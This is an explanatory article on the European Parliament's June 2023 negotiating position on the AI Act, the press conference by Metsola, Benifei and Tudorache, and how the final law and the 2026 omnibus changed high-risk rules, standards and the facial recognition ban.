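# The June 2023 press conference on the European Parliament's AI Act negotiating position

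## The vote of 14 June 2023 and the press conference that followed

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament, sitting in Strasbourg, adopted its negotiating position on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. Straight afterwards Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who had led the drafting of the position, took questions from journalists beside Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

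When Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, it still had to agree a final text of the AI Act with the governments of the member states. Much of what the speakers told the press that day concerned wording that later changed. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The 2021 proposal and its risk tiers

The EU had relied on non-binding guidance before the European Commission, its executive, proposed the law in April 2021. Madiega (2023) gives the reasons for the proposal in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for members by Parliament's research service. AI systems are often opaque, so people cannot follow how they reach a result. They are also complex, depend heavily on data, may keep changing after release, and can act with some autonomy. Lawmakers concluded that existing legislation did not adequately address these risks. For instance, a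 rejected job applicant may have a right not to suffer discrimination but no way to find out how the software ranked the applications.

The Commission chose to sort AI systems mainly by use, with heavier duties for higher risk. *EU AI Act Text Passed by Majority Vote ahead of Trilogues* (2023), a same-day summary by the compliance firm Holistic AI, lists four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Examples | Treatment under the 2021 proposal |
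|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; live facial recognition by police in public places | A ban, with a limited number of exceptions for the police |
| High | Systems for education, hiring, policing and the courts | Permission to sell and use the system if it meets set requirements and passes a conformity assessment, a check against those requirements |
| Limited | Chatbots | Light transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
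| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

The same technique can fall into different tiers under this scheme. A text-analysis program that filters junk mail carries minimal risk, while a similar one that ranks job applications is a high-risk system. The scheme works less well for a model that has no single use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal, and people were soon using it for many purposes, including coursework, computer code and legal drafts. Parliament spent part of the spring of 2023 writing separate rules for such models.

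### From proposal to law

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a bill, then the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide how they want to amend it. The bill becomes law only if both adopt the same text.

The Council agreed its position first, on 6 December 2022, according to *In the global race to regulate AI* (2023), an overview by the law firm Slaughter and May. It wanted to let police use biometric identification in public places in exceptional cases. It also proposed some requirements for general-purpose AI, but left the detail to implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission usually adopts.

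Parliament's Internal Market Committee, which also handles consumer protection, shared responsibility for the bill with the Civil Liberties Committee, whose remit includes policing and the courts. Each committee supplied one of the two co-rapporteurs, the members who jointly draft Parliament's position and then negotiate for it. On 11 May 2023 the committees adopted the joint report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*, by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, The Left was the only political group that did not support the report. Two groups on the right, Identity and Democracy and the European Conservatives and Reformists, were split.

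The full Parliament debated the report on 13 June and voted on it the next day. Members rejected the amendments on live facial recognition from Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The committee's text passed unchanged, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). About four in five members taking part voted in favour in both the committee and the full Parliament, counting abstentions as taking part.

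Parliament had adopted a negotiating mandate, its opening position for talks with the Council. According to the verbatim record of the vote, the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), Tudorache ended the sitting by thanking members "no matter how you voted" and asking, under Rule 59(4) of Parliament's rules of procedure, for the bill to go back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. "In fact, we start tonight," Tudorache added, and Parliament approved the request. Some of the day's coverage missed this step. IR Impact, a publication for investor-relations staff, reported in *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation* (2023) that lawmakers had passed "the text of the law", although the article later mentioned the negotiations ahead.

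Those negotiations take place in trilogues, closed meetings where small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission work towards one text. The first began on the evening of the vote but was little more than an opening. A week later Benifei confirmed that the first political negotiations would take place on 18 July, under the Spanish presidency of the Council (Agence Europe, *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue*). The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, with formal votes still to come (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). In its final vote on 13 March 2024, Parliament approved the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Eunews, 2024). The Council then approved it too. The EU has since reopened the law once, with the AI omnibus, which Parliament approved in June 2026. The omnibus postponed some of the Act's obligations and banned "nudifier" tools,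 which produce fake nude images of real people. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes a debate in which some groups thought the changes did not go far enough and others thought them unnecessary.

### What the mandate changed

Parliament's amendments made the Commission's bill stricter in most respects. They extended the bans to all live remote biometric identification in public places, predictive policing, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, emotion recognition in settings such as schools and workplaces, and systems that sort people by sensitive traits such as race or religion. They also added systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users to the high-risk list. However, a system in a listed use would now count as high-risk only if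 it posed a significant risk. According to Holistic AI, a provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk could notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. Organisations deploying high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, would have their own duties, with additional ones for generative AI such as ChatGPT. People would have stronger rights to complain about AI systems, and to receive an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected their rights. A new EU body, the AI Office, would help national authorities apply the law consistently. The maximum fine for prohibited practices rose to €40 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU AI Act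 key takeaways from the European Parliament's negotiations* (2023). To limit the effect on innovation, Parliament largely exempted research and open-source components, and kept the Commission's plan for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under a public authority's supervision before putting it on the market.

### The speakers and the setting

Benifei, an Italian from the Democratic Party, sat with the Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group, and was co-rapporteur for the Internal Market Committee. Tudorache, a Romanian, belonged to the liberal group Renew Europe. Parliament's release on the final vote of 2024, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, names him as co-rapporteur for the Civil Liberties Committee. Both were due to begin negotiating with the Council within hours, so their answers to the press were also signals to the Council, and not every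 firm statement about the final law should be read as a forecast.

As Parliament's president, Metsola represented the whole institution. Presidents do not negotiate individual bills, so Metsola could present the result and its political meaning but had not helped negotiate the articles. Metsola also belonged to the EPP, the group that had just lost the votes on live facial recognition.

Parliament scheduled the press conference for 13.30, immediately after the noon vote, according to a media notice republished by IEU Monitoring (2023). An earlier agenda note, also in IEU Monitoring (2023), had given the time as 14.00 and listed only the two co-rapporteurs. The press conference took place in Parliament's Daphne Caruana Galizia press room in Strasbourg. Accredited journalists could attend in person or ask questions remotely through the online interpreting platform Interactio. Interpreters worked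 in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Romanian, and Parliament streamed the event live.

### The record of what the speakers said

Parliament recorded the press conference, and EFDPO's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023), a notice from the European federation of data protection officers, listed the recording two days later. The written reports are all partial. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* gives the fullest account of the co-rapporteurs' answers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covered Metsola's opening remarks and the main points of Tudorache's presentation. Holistic AI arranged its summary by topic and paraphrased nearly everything, so the summary is more useful for the range of subjects than for exact wording. It also has at least one error, dating the Council's December 2022 position to December 2023.

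These reports record the answers much more fully than the questions, most of which have to be inferred. Holistic AI's summary directly mentions one question, about whether the AI Act would have a "Brussels effect", meaning that companies and governments outside the EU would follow its rules, as many did with the EU's data protection law. The summary also refers to concerns about crowd surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics and disinformation before the 2024 European elections. Those probably came from the floor too, though the summary does not name who raised them.

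Translation can also distort quoted remarks. Agence Europe's English article is translated from French, so a remark it reports may have passed through two languages. In IR Impact's version, Metsola spoke of "not being afraid of the future". *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023), from the Bulgarian news site Novinite, renders the same passage as a warning that "we can't afford to stand still and not worry about the future". IR Impact's version fits the rest of her remarks, which were about seizing the opportunities of new technology, and Novinite's looks like a translation error.

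Several reports also mix remarks made at the press conference with quotations that Parliament had prepared for its press release. The Bulgarian Industrial Association (BIA) reproduced that release as *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. It contains a statement from each co-rapporteur and then announces that they "will hold a press conference" at 13.30, so the statements were complete before journalists asked any questions. Baker McKenzie nevertheless attributed to the press conference a phrase about "the European values of democracy, fundamental rights and the rule of law", which matches Tudorache's statement in the release almost word for word. IAPP included Benifei's line "All eyes are on us today", also from the release, in its report on the press conference without giving its source.

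The speakers may have repeated such lines aloud. But an answer to a question can show what a negotiator was willing to say when pressed, including where the two co-rapporteurs had no agreed line, while a prepared statement gives the message Parliament wanted to send. Benifei, for example, described one suggestion about the timetable as "a personal opinion", a qualification that would be out of place in a press release.

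Speeches in the chamber are another source of quotations, and they overlap with the release. Benifei opened the debate on 13 June by telling members, in Italian, that the whole world was watching and that Europe had gone ahead while Big Tech companies raised alarms about what they had created. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the verbatim record of the debate, includes the speech. The statement in the next day's release is close to a condensed English version of it.

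Benifei most likely said "we have made history today" at the press conference. Agence Europe quotes him as saying it after the vote, without naming the occasion. An AFP report in The Times of Israel, *EU moves one step closer to 'historic' rules* (2023), has the same sentence, followed by the same point about Europe's dialogue with the rest of the world. The words are not in the press release, and Benifei spoke in the chamber only before the vote. Tudorache's remarks in IR Impact about the dangers of GPT models cannot be placed in this way, because IR Impact does not name the occasion and none of the other reports include them.

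## How the speakers presented the law: balance, technical standards and global reach

### The opening statements

Metsola, Benifei and Tudorache all presented the AI Act as a law that would protect people without holding back the technology, and expected it to matter outside Europe. Metsola, whose remarks were the broadest, called the text balanced and centred on people, according to Novinite, and predicted that it would be a global standard for years to come. She said that AI needed clear and lasting limits, and that she would not compromise on the need for technical progress to go together with fundamental rights and democratic values. She also argued that lawmakers would have to rethink legislation now that access to AI was unlimited. IAPP quotes her as saying, "Europe is leading and will continue to lead in AI legislation."

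Agence Europe reports that Benifei said Parliament had "made history" because the vote had set the terms for a dialogue with the rest of the world, and because it would now be possible to build AI that was responsible in the face of "the systemic risks it represents". In the chamber the day before, he had called the bill the first law of its kind in the world.

Tudorache's presentation, which IAPP summarises, had more legal content. He said Parliament had balanced citizens' rights with innovation, protecting rights through redress, transparency and impact assessments, and helping innovation through regulatory sandboxes and technical standards. He also wanted democracies to converge on common rules for AI. Finally, he said AI must not leave citizens behind. People would need education on how to bring AI into their work, or there would "be forces in society who will resist".

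The final Act did include a duty on education, which required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The AI omnibus weakened this duty in 2026, and companies now only have to take measures to support that literacy. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its recitals that the stricter duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

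### Existing risks and warnings of extinction

Two weeks before the vote, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Benifei addressed such warnings in his speech of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), describing alarms, many of them from Big Tech, about sentient algorithms wiping out the human race. He told members that Parliament had worked on an answer to risks that already existed rather than futuristic ones.

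He went on to warn of discrimination, illegal content produced by systems such as ChatGPT, the environmental cost of training large models, and surveillance. He also mentioned employers who bring in AI without consulting unions or telling workers. Tudorache, speaking next, used the companies' fears differently, arguing that if the "digital giants" were afraid of their own products, that was one more reason not to rely on them to regulate themselves.

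Benifei treated the extinction warnings as a distraction from harms that lawmakers could already describe and regulate, but he did not argue that the warnings were wrong. The final Act went further than his speech suggested. It has rules on "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the possible risks listed in its recitals include losing control of models that do not act as people intend.

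### Balance between protection and innovation

Tudorache's main example of support for innovation was the regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a company testing software that reads medical scans, for instance, gets guidance on complying with the law, and the supervising authority learns about the technology and where the rules need improvement.

The Commission had only wanted to encourage member states to set up sandboxes. Parliament wanted every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others, according to the mandate's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Companies would take part voluntarily, and small firms and start-ups would have easy access. If testing revealed a significant risk, the company would have to reduce it immediately or suspend the work.

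The final Act kept the requirement that governments set up sandboxes, but they have been slow to do so. The omnibus postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The omnibus also lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox, with priority access for smaller companies.

Parliament's other concession to companies was more controversial. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, any system for a listed use, such as evaluating job-seekers or deciding who gets welfare benefits, was automatically high-risk. Parliament added the condition that the system pose a significant risk, which would exempt harmless tools in sensitive fields, such as a program that files job applications by date. Providers could claim this exemption themselves, subject to the three-month review by the authorities.

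IAPP reported that Access Now, a digital-rights group, called the vote "historic" but described this change as a "loophole" based on self-assessment. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, made the same objection that day. *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) reports that BEUC's deputy head, Ursula Pachl, regretted that businesses could decide whether their own system was high-risk and so "escape from the main rules of the law".

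During the trilogues, more than 100 organisations, including both groups, asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's rule. Access Now's *Joint statement* argues that companies and authorities in different countries would interpret "high-risk" differently, that authorities lacked the resources to check enough of the companies' assessments, and that unscrupulous developers could avoid the requirements and gain an advantage over responsible ones. The Council had its own exception, for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, so neither the Parliament nor the Council was defending the automatic rule.

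Three days after the vote, Benifei told the radio station Euradio that developers who thought a listed system posed no significant risk "can ask for an exception and they will go to national authorities" (L'Hostis, 2023, *Plénière au Parlement : Brando Benifei*). Everyone else would have to go through a conformity assessment. He was answering a question about how Parliament chose the high-risk areas, not replying directly to Access Now or BEUC, but his answer bears on their objection. Under the mandate, a public authority would at least have learned of each exemption and had time to stop it. However, "ask for an exception" makes the procedure sound stricter than it was, because the company made the first judgement, which stood unless the authority objected in time.

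The final Article 6 keeps the exception but drops the three-month review. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

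A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the exception could cover a program that converts CVs into a standard format but not one that scores applicants on their personal data.

The provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The omnibus kept these duties but reduced the information providers must register.

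The grounds for an exemption are more precise than in Parliament's text, but the check comes later. Authorities no longer have to look at each case before the exemption takes effect, so Benifei's answer does not describe the law that the EU adopted. BEUC's concern on this point was largely borne out. In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers*, its comment on the December 2023 deal, BEUC complained more broadly about "over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate".

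### Technical standards and the delay to the high-risk rules

Tudorache also promised companies more legal certainty than they had under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law. He said the AI Act came with "a very clear mandate for standard setting", whereas with the GDPR lawmakers had "left companies to struggle with legal definitions".

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. A provider must, for example, use suitable training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not set the tests or the thresholds. Harmonised standards are meant to fill this gap:

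1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write technical specifications for a requirement.
2. Committees of experts draft and agree the standard.
3. If the Commission accepts it, the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirement.

Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that their method is good enough. Tudorache described the standard-setting process as "bottom-up", according to Holistic AI. This fits the drafting, since the experts come largely from industry and national standards bodies, but the Commission decides what to request and whether to accept the result.

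The Commission had sent its request in May 2023, about three weeks before Parliament's vote, with a deadline at the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, missed it. The omnibus records the delay but doesn't explain it. The timetable was tight from the start. Standards bodies work by consensus, which often takes years, and the committees started more than a year before the Act had its final wording. They also had to write technical specifications for protecting fundamental rights, a subject that product standards had rarely covered.

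In the debate of 13 June, Axel Voss, a German EPP member who spoke for the Legal Affairs Committee, called on the Commission and the standards bodies to provide technical standards in time and warned against repeating the mistakes of the GDPR. Tudorache also mentioned those mistakes in the debate, but in connection with enforcement.

By 2025 the high-risk rules were due to apply within a year, but companies still did not have the standards, and some member states had not yet set up the authorities to supervise them. The Commission proposed the omnibus, which changed the dates when the rules apply, in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

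| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Council of the EU adopted the omnibus on 29 June, as its *Voting result* (2026) shows. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the first of the original deadlines.

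The case for the delay was mainly practical. According to the omnibus's recitals, applying the rules without standards or national authorities would have raised costs significantly and made the rules less effective. Michael McNamara of Renew Europe, one of Parliament's two negotiators, argued that the omnibus created legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Arba Kokalari of the EPP, the other negotiator, made a more political case. In remarks quoted in Parliament's press release, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers, "We are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", and promised them less red tape.

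The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and thought that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", Agence Europe reported. Several groups on the right complained instead that the omnibus did too little to simplify the rules, and Renew Europe, McNamara's own group, agreed.

The practical case for the new dates is strong, because a company cannot easily prove compliance when nobody has settled how to measure it. But the people these systems assess may wait longer for protection than the dates suggest. If a type of high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the rules apply, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the requirements until the design changes significantly. A recruitment program first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

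Tudorache was right that companies would need standards, but the mandated standards were not ready in time. White & Case noted in summer 2026 that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards are late again.

### A shared definition of AI

Tudorache told the press conference that Parliament's definition of AI matched those of the United States and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The definition determines which software the Act covers. A shared definition makes it easier for a company to work out whether several countries' rules apply to the same product. Holistic AI printed the mandate's wording beside the OECD's and the Council's. The table adds the two definitions that followed.

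| Definition | Whose objectives | How the system produces its output |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives that humans define | No method given |
| Council, December 2022 | A given set of objectives | Infers how to reach them, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
| Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Explicit or implicit objectives | No method given |
| OECD, revised November 2023 | Explicit or implicit objectives | Infers from its input how to generate output |
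| Final AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit objectives | Infers from its input how to generate output |

The mandate's definition of AI was close to the OECD's, but it dropped the condition that humans define the objectives, which fits badly with systems that learn goals from data. Five months later the OECD made the same change and added the idea of inference, which helps to separate AI from ordinary software that only follows rules written by people. The EU then adopted nearly all of the OECD's revised text. Tudorache got the convergence he wanted on the definition, although sharing a definition does not commit any country to similar rules.

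### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may apply the rules to their products everywhere because one version is cheaper than several, and foreign lawmakers may copy them into their own law.

The Brussels effect goes beyond the Act's direct legal reach. Article 2 covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, including one based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American company that sells hiring software in France must therefore make that product comply. The Brussels effect would begin if the company also changed the version it sells in Texas, or if Texas passed a similar law.

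Several politicians hoped for such an effect. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, called the Act a chance "to put a big line under the Brussels effect", apparently meaning to emphasise it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, thought Europe could gradually establish a world standard. Tudorache predicted in Parliament's press release, reproduced by BIA, that the Act would "set the tone worldwide".

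At the press conference Tudorache was more cautious, saying the Brussels effect "will not suffice" because AI technology is the same everywhere and like-minded democracies need to work together on it. When a journalist asked whether the Act would repeat the GDPR's influence, both co-rapporteurs stressed international cooperation, according to Holistic AI. They expected the Act to complement work in the United States and the G7.

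The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest thing to the agreement among democracies that Tudorache had in mind. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention requires respect for principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, but it is much less detailed than the AI Act and excludes national security. It is weak evidence of a Brussels effect because preparatory work began in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

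In June 2023 Breton announced a trip to South Korea and Japan, whose governments he described as "keen to engage with us, particularly on AI" (European Commission, 2023). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in placing extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and in requiring labels on AI-generated content. But it has no comparable list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000. Japan's AI law of May 2025 is less like the EU's. It promotes AI research and use, relies on companies to cooperate, and contains no fines.

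Foreign lawmakers have so far borrowed only parts of the EU's approach, which fits Tudorache's caution better than Metsola's prediction of a global standard. It is too early to judge how far companies will apply the high-risk rules worldwide, because they do not have to follow them even in the EU until December 2027.

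## The ban on live facial recognition

The EPP supported most of the mandate but tried to weaken its ban on live facial recognition. In a live system, cameras film everyone who passes through a street or station. Software converts each face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates on a watchlist. If two are similar enough, a police officer gets an alert and can stop the person immediately. The AI Act calls this "real-time" remote biometric identification. "Post" identification makes the same comparison later, using recorded footage.

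The exceptions to the ban were as contentious as the ban itself, because using live facial recognition to find one missing child involves checking the face of every passer-by.

### The positions in June 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned the police from using live identification in public places, with three exceptions. The police could use it to search for victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects of serious crimes. A crime counted as serious if it was among the 32 types of offence in the EU's arrest warrant law and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use, in advance unless the case was urgent.

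The Council wanted to keep these exceptions and widen the last one to cover other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

Parliament removed all the exceptions and extended the ban to private users, such as shops. But it would let the police search recordings after a serious crime if a court authorised it. The committees held a separate vote on the ban on 11 May 2023 and approved it by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. Agence Europe reported that the co-rapporteurs had expected a closer result.

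### The EPP's amendments

The EPP had obtained the exception for recordings as part of the compromise between the groups, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*. In the week before the plenary vote, the EPP surprised the other groups by tabling amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions for live use.

In the debate of 13 June, Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens asked whether the EPP was going behind the backs of Parliament's own negotiators. Andreas Schwab of the EPP denied it, saying that the group had also asked for a separate vote in committee and that many members outside the EPP shared its concerns. One of them was Andrus Ansip of Renew Europe, Tudorache's group, who opposed a complete ban in a written statement and wanted courts to be able to authorise live use against especially serious crimes.

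Jeroen Lenaers, arguing for the EPP, said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing, so the police need every available tool. Other EPP speakers stressed the safeguards. Pilar del Castillo wanted court authorisation and a time limit for each use. Henna Virkkunen, who became the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy in December 2024, also wanted a court decision. Javier Zarzalejos objected that opponents kept mentioning China to silence legitimate concerns about security.

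The group was less clear about which exceptions it wanted. Schwab mentioned only two, for missing children and terrorism. Lenaers also wanted to use the technology against serious criminals, and Geoffroy Didier specified offences punishable by at least three years in prison. This exception was potentially the widest, because the police are always looking for suspects.

Patrick Breyer, a Green member, objected that the exceptions could justify permanent surveillance because courts have thousands of people on wanted lists at any time. Benifei argued that the cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, particularly for women, children and people who are not white.

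Neither side gave much evidence about how well the technology worked. Lenaers's figure shows why speed matters after an abduction, but not how often live recognition would find the child in time. Benifei cited no studies for his claim about public safety. Breyer's argument is stronger because it would hold even if the software made no errors. However, it applies much better to the search for suspects than to a short search for one child.

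Benifei answered the EPP at the end of the debate by pointing to the exception for recordings. Since abduction is a serious crime, the police could ask a judge for permission to search railway station footage for the child's face. They might learn which train the child had taken, but they would not get an alert when the child walked past the next camera. The exception was also less useful for preventing an attack, because it applied only after a serious crime had taken place.

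Parliament rejected the EPP's amendments the next day.

### What the co-rapporteurs told the press

Benifei told journalists that the vote had given Parliament more leverage in the talks with the Council, and dismissed the EPP's security argument as propaganda. Agence Europe quotes him as saying that the attempt to reopen the agreement had "totally failed" and that the EPP's attitude would be "entirely constructive", since a very large majority of its members had supported the report.

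That support was for the mandate as a whole. On live facial recognition, the EPP agreed with the Council, so its members had little reason to insist on a full ban if the governments resisted.

Tudorache said he would enter the negotiations with a mandate and not with "red lines" on which he would refuse to compromise. This left more room for a deal than Benifei had the day before, when he promised in the chamber to fight the Council for Parliament's approach.

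Tudorache also described the mandate as more permissive than it was. He told the press that the Commission had wanted an exemption for law enforcement, whereas Parliament's text allowed use "with the explicit authorisation of the courts". The text allowed this only for recordings and banned live identification outright. The Commission's exceptions had also already required authorisation.

### The French Olympics law

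According to The Guardian, Tudorache said the AI Act would have prevented a French law enabling live facial recognition at the 2024 Olympics. France had no such law, and its Olympics law of 19 May 2023 expressly excluded biometric identification and facial recognition. That law allowed a trial of software that analyses video from cameras and drones at large events to detect situations such as an abandoned bag, a fire, a crowd surge or a person in a restricted area.

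If the software detects an unattended bag on a station platform, for example, it alerts an operator, who checks the image and decides what to do. It does not identify who left the bag. Critics argued that software that analyses how people move is biometric in practice, and that the trial would make more intrusive surveillance easier to introduce. But Parliament's ban covered systems that identify people, so it would not have stopped the trial.

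Tudorache may instead have been thinking of a bill that the French Senate passed on 12 June 2023, two days before the press conference. It provided for a three-year trial of live facial recognition in limited cases, including terrorism. Parliament's ban would have conflicted with that bill, but the bill had passed only one chamber and was not the Olympics law. Holistic AI's summary of the press conference refers to crowd surveillance at the Games, which fits the May law better.

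The AI Act could not have affected the Games in any case. It entered into force while they were under way, and its bans did not apply until the following February.

### The missing bans on uses against migrants

The EPP thought the bans went too far, but others wanted more of them. In *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), Access Now welcomed the full ban on live identification but criticised the lack of bans on AI used in migration. It wanted to prohibit automated risk assessments of individual migrants, and software that predicts migration movements when authorities use it to stop people from travelling. Access Now policy analyst Caterina Rodelli said the omission showed that the EU did not seek to protect fundamental rights "when migrant people are the rights-holders".

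Parliament's text classified more migration systems as high-risk and brought the EU's migration databases under the law, although Access Now thought their operators had too long to comply. An authority could therefore use software to assess whether an asylum seeker posed a risk, if the software met the requirements for data, documentation and human oversight. Access Now considered some of these uses unacceptable even with safeguards.

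In the debate, Cornelia Ernst of The Left refused to support rules that would help "perfect" human rights violations at the EU's external borders. Sara Skyttedal of the EPP argued that it would be unwise to stop authorities from using AI to guard borders and control migration.

The final law did not add the bans Access Now wanted, and it dropped Parliament's ban on emotion recognition in policing and border management. The Act's recitals exclude border control areas from its definition of publicly accessible spaces, so the restrictions on live facial recognition do not apply there.

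### The exceptions in the final law

Parliament gave up the full ban in the December 2023 deal with the Council. Article 5 of the final Act prohibits the police from using live identification in public places, except where strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
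- locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

These are close to the exceptions the EPP had failed to restore in June, but the list of crimes is half as long as the Commission's and the sentence threshold is a year higher.

Article 5 also sets conditions for each search. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, within limits on time and place. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve the search beforehand. In an urgent case, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately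 and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to the national data protection and market surveillance authorities.

Police forces can use an exception in Article 5 only after their member state passes a law allowing it. A member state may allow fewer exceptions than Article 5 does, or none.

Article 26 of the adopted Act governs searches of recordings and is weaker than Parliament's text. The police must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval within 48 hours of starting a search for a suspect or a convicted person. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. For example, if a camera films a burglar leaving a house, the police can compare the burglar's face with a police database without approval. According to the European Parliament's press release on the December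 deal, searches of recordings would be limited to serious crimes, but the adopted article refers to any criminal offence. The article does prohibit untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person.

| | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public places | Full ban | Ban with three exceptions, which need a national law |
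| Live identification by private users in public places | Full ban | Outside this ban; high-risk rules and data protection law apply |
| Searches of recordings | Only for serious crimes, with a court's prior authorisation | For any offence; approval can follow within 48 hours and is not always necessary |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
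| Untargeted scraping of facial images for databases | Ban | Ban |

Benifei was partly right that the June vote would help Parliament. The final exceptions are narrower and have more safeguards than those the Commission and the Council had wanted. But Parliament lost the full ban, and Tudorache's refusal to speak of "red lines" was a better guide to the result.

### How governments have used the exceptions

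The ban and its exceptions have applied since 2 February 2025. The AI omnibus postponed the rule for recordings, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027, but data protection law already sets limits. In Austria, the police compared a photograph from a protest with more than 600,000 faces in a database and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The country's data protection authority ruled the search unlawful, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the campaign group that brought the complaint.

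The German state of Hesse passed its own law on live facial recognition, and police began using the technology around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025 to look for missing people and terrorism suspects, among others. In March 2025, Hungary extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Such offences are not on the Article 5 list, so identifying marchers live would break the Act, while searching recordings afterwards would come under the weaker rule.

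Italy has had the most public dispute with the Commission. In the June 2023 debate, Benifei named the Italian interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, among ministers whose words worried him. He probably meant Piantedosi's plan for facial recognition cameras in Rome, Milan and Naples, which Biometric Update's *Italy considers new biometric surveillance pilots amidst opposition's concerns* describes. Italy also has a moratorium on facial recognition in public places, which its parliament extended in early 2026 to the end of 2027, according to the campaign coalition Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026). The moratorium exempts police systems that the data protection authority approves.

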